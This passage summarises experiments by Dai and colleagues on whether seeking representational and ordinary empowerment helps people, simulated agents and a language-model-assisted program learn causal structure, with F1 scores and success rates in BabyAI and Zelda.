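This formula does not require the models to be accurate. Someone who can write any of 1,024 theories in a notebook has 10 bits of control over the notebook, even if all the theories are false. In their experiments, Dai and colleagues connect the measure to the world by counting two models as different only if plans based on them achieve different goals. This makes accuracy matter, but unlike the original measure, theirs depends on goals.

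In the flask experiment, where people chose coarse, medium or fine readings, use of medium readings rose from 35% to 46% over the four tasks. People who used medium readings more also achieved somewhat more goals (r = 0.24), but there was no reliable evidence that individuals did better on the tasks where they used them more. Representational empowerment best predicted which readings people chose, while ordinary empowerment best predicted where they intervened.

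The researchers then simulated agents facing a similar problem, which tests more directly whether seeking empowerment improves causal knowledge. They generated 30 causal networks of ten variables and gave the agents ten tasks on each, five for training and five for testing. Each task involved four to seven of the variables and allowed 1,000 interventions. The agents had to choose how finely to measure and where to intervene, and the researchers varied what guided each choice. The table gives F1 scores for the causal connections the agents found in the test tasks when medium readings were the best choice.

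| What guided the choice of readings | What guided the choice of intervention | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.703 |
| Representational empowerment | Information gain | 0.596 |
| Representational empowerment | Representational empowerment | 0.592 |
| Representational empowerment | Chance | 0.507 |
| Information gain | Ordinary empowerment | 0.425 |
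| Information gain | Information gain | 0.383 |
| Chance | Ordinary empowerment | 0.376 |
| Chance | Chance | 0.365 |
| Ordinary empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.120 |

Agents that used ordinary empowerment for both choices learned much less accurate causal models than agents that chose at random. They preferred fine readings even when they were too noisy, because the researchers' score for ordinary empowerment grew with the number of possible values. A full calculation of channel capacity would have subtracted the noise, so some of the failure may come from how the researchers estimated empowerment.

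But when representational empowerment guided the choice of readings, ordinary empowerment was the best guide to where to intervene, scoring 0.703 against 0.596 for information gain. It hardly helped when agents chose their readings at random. These results are good evidence for a limited version of Gopnik's claim, that an agent that already has a suitable way to describe the world can learn its causes by looking for control.

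Representational empowerment didn't always favour medium readings. When fine readings were the most reliable, agents chose them 97% of the time. When coarse readings were the most reliable, agents still chose fine ones 91% of the time, because 1,000 interventions were enough to average out the noise. With only 20 interventions, they chose coarse readings 59% of the time.

In these simulations, the agents chose from a fixed list of readings and variables, but the last experiment had no such list. Instead, a large language model proposed concepts and rules for two kinds of grid-based game, and a program kept those that helped it achieve goals it couldn't achieve before. On unfamiliar levels, this program succeeded 47% of the time in BabyAI, where players fetch objects and open doors, and 48% of the time in a version of Zelda. A program that kept every reliable rule succeeded 3% of the time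 in BabyAI and 6% in Zelda. All these figures are averages of three runs.

The selective program kept general rules, such as getting a key before going on, and discarded rules for picking up an object in one place, even though those rules worked. The general rules are useful causal knowledge, but they describe how to reach goals, so what the program learns depends on which goals it practises. One BabyAI level required putting certain objects next to each other, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. All the practice goals had involved a single object or the player's own state. Even when the language model proposed a concept for "next to", no practice goal required it, so the program had no basis for keeping it.
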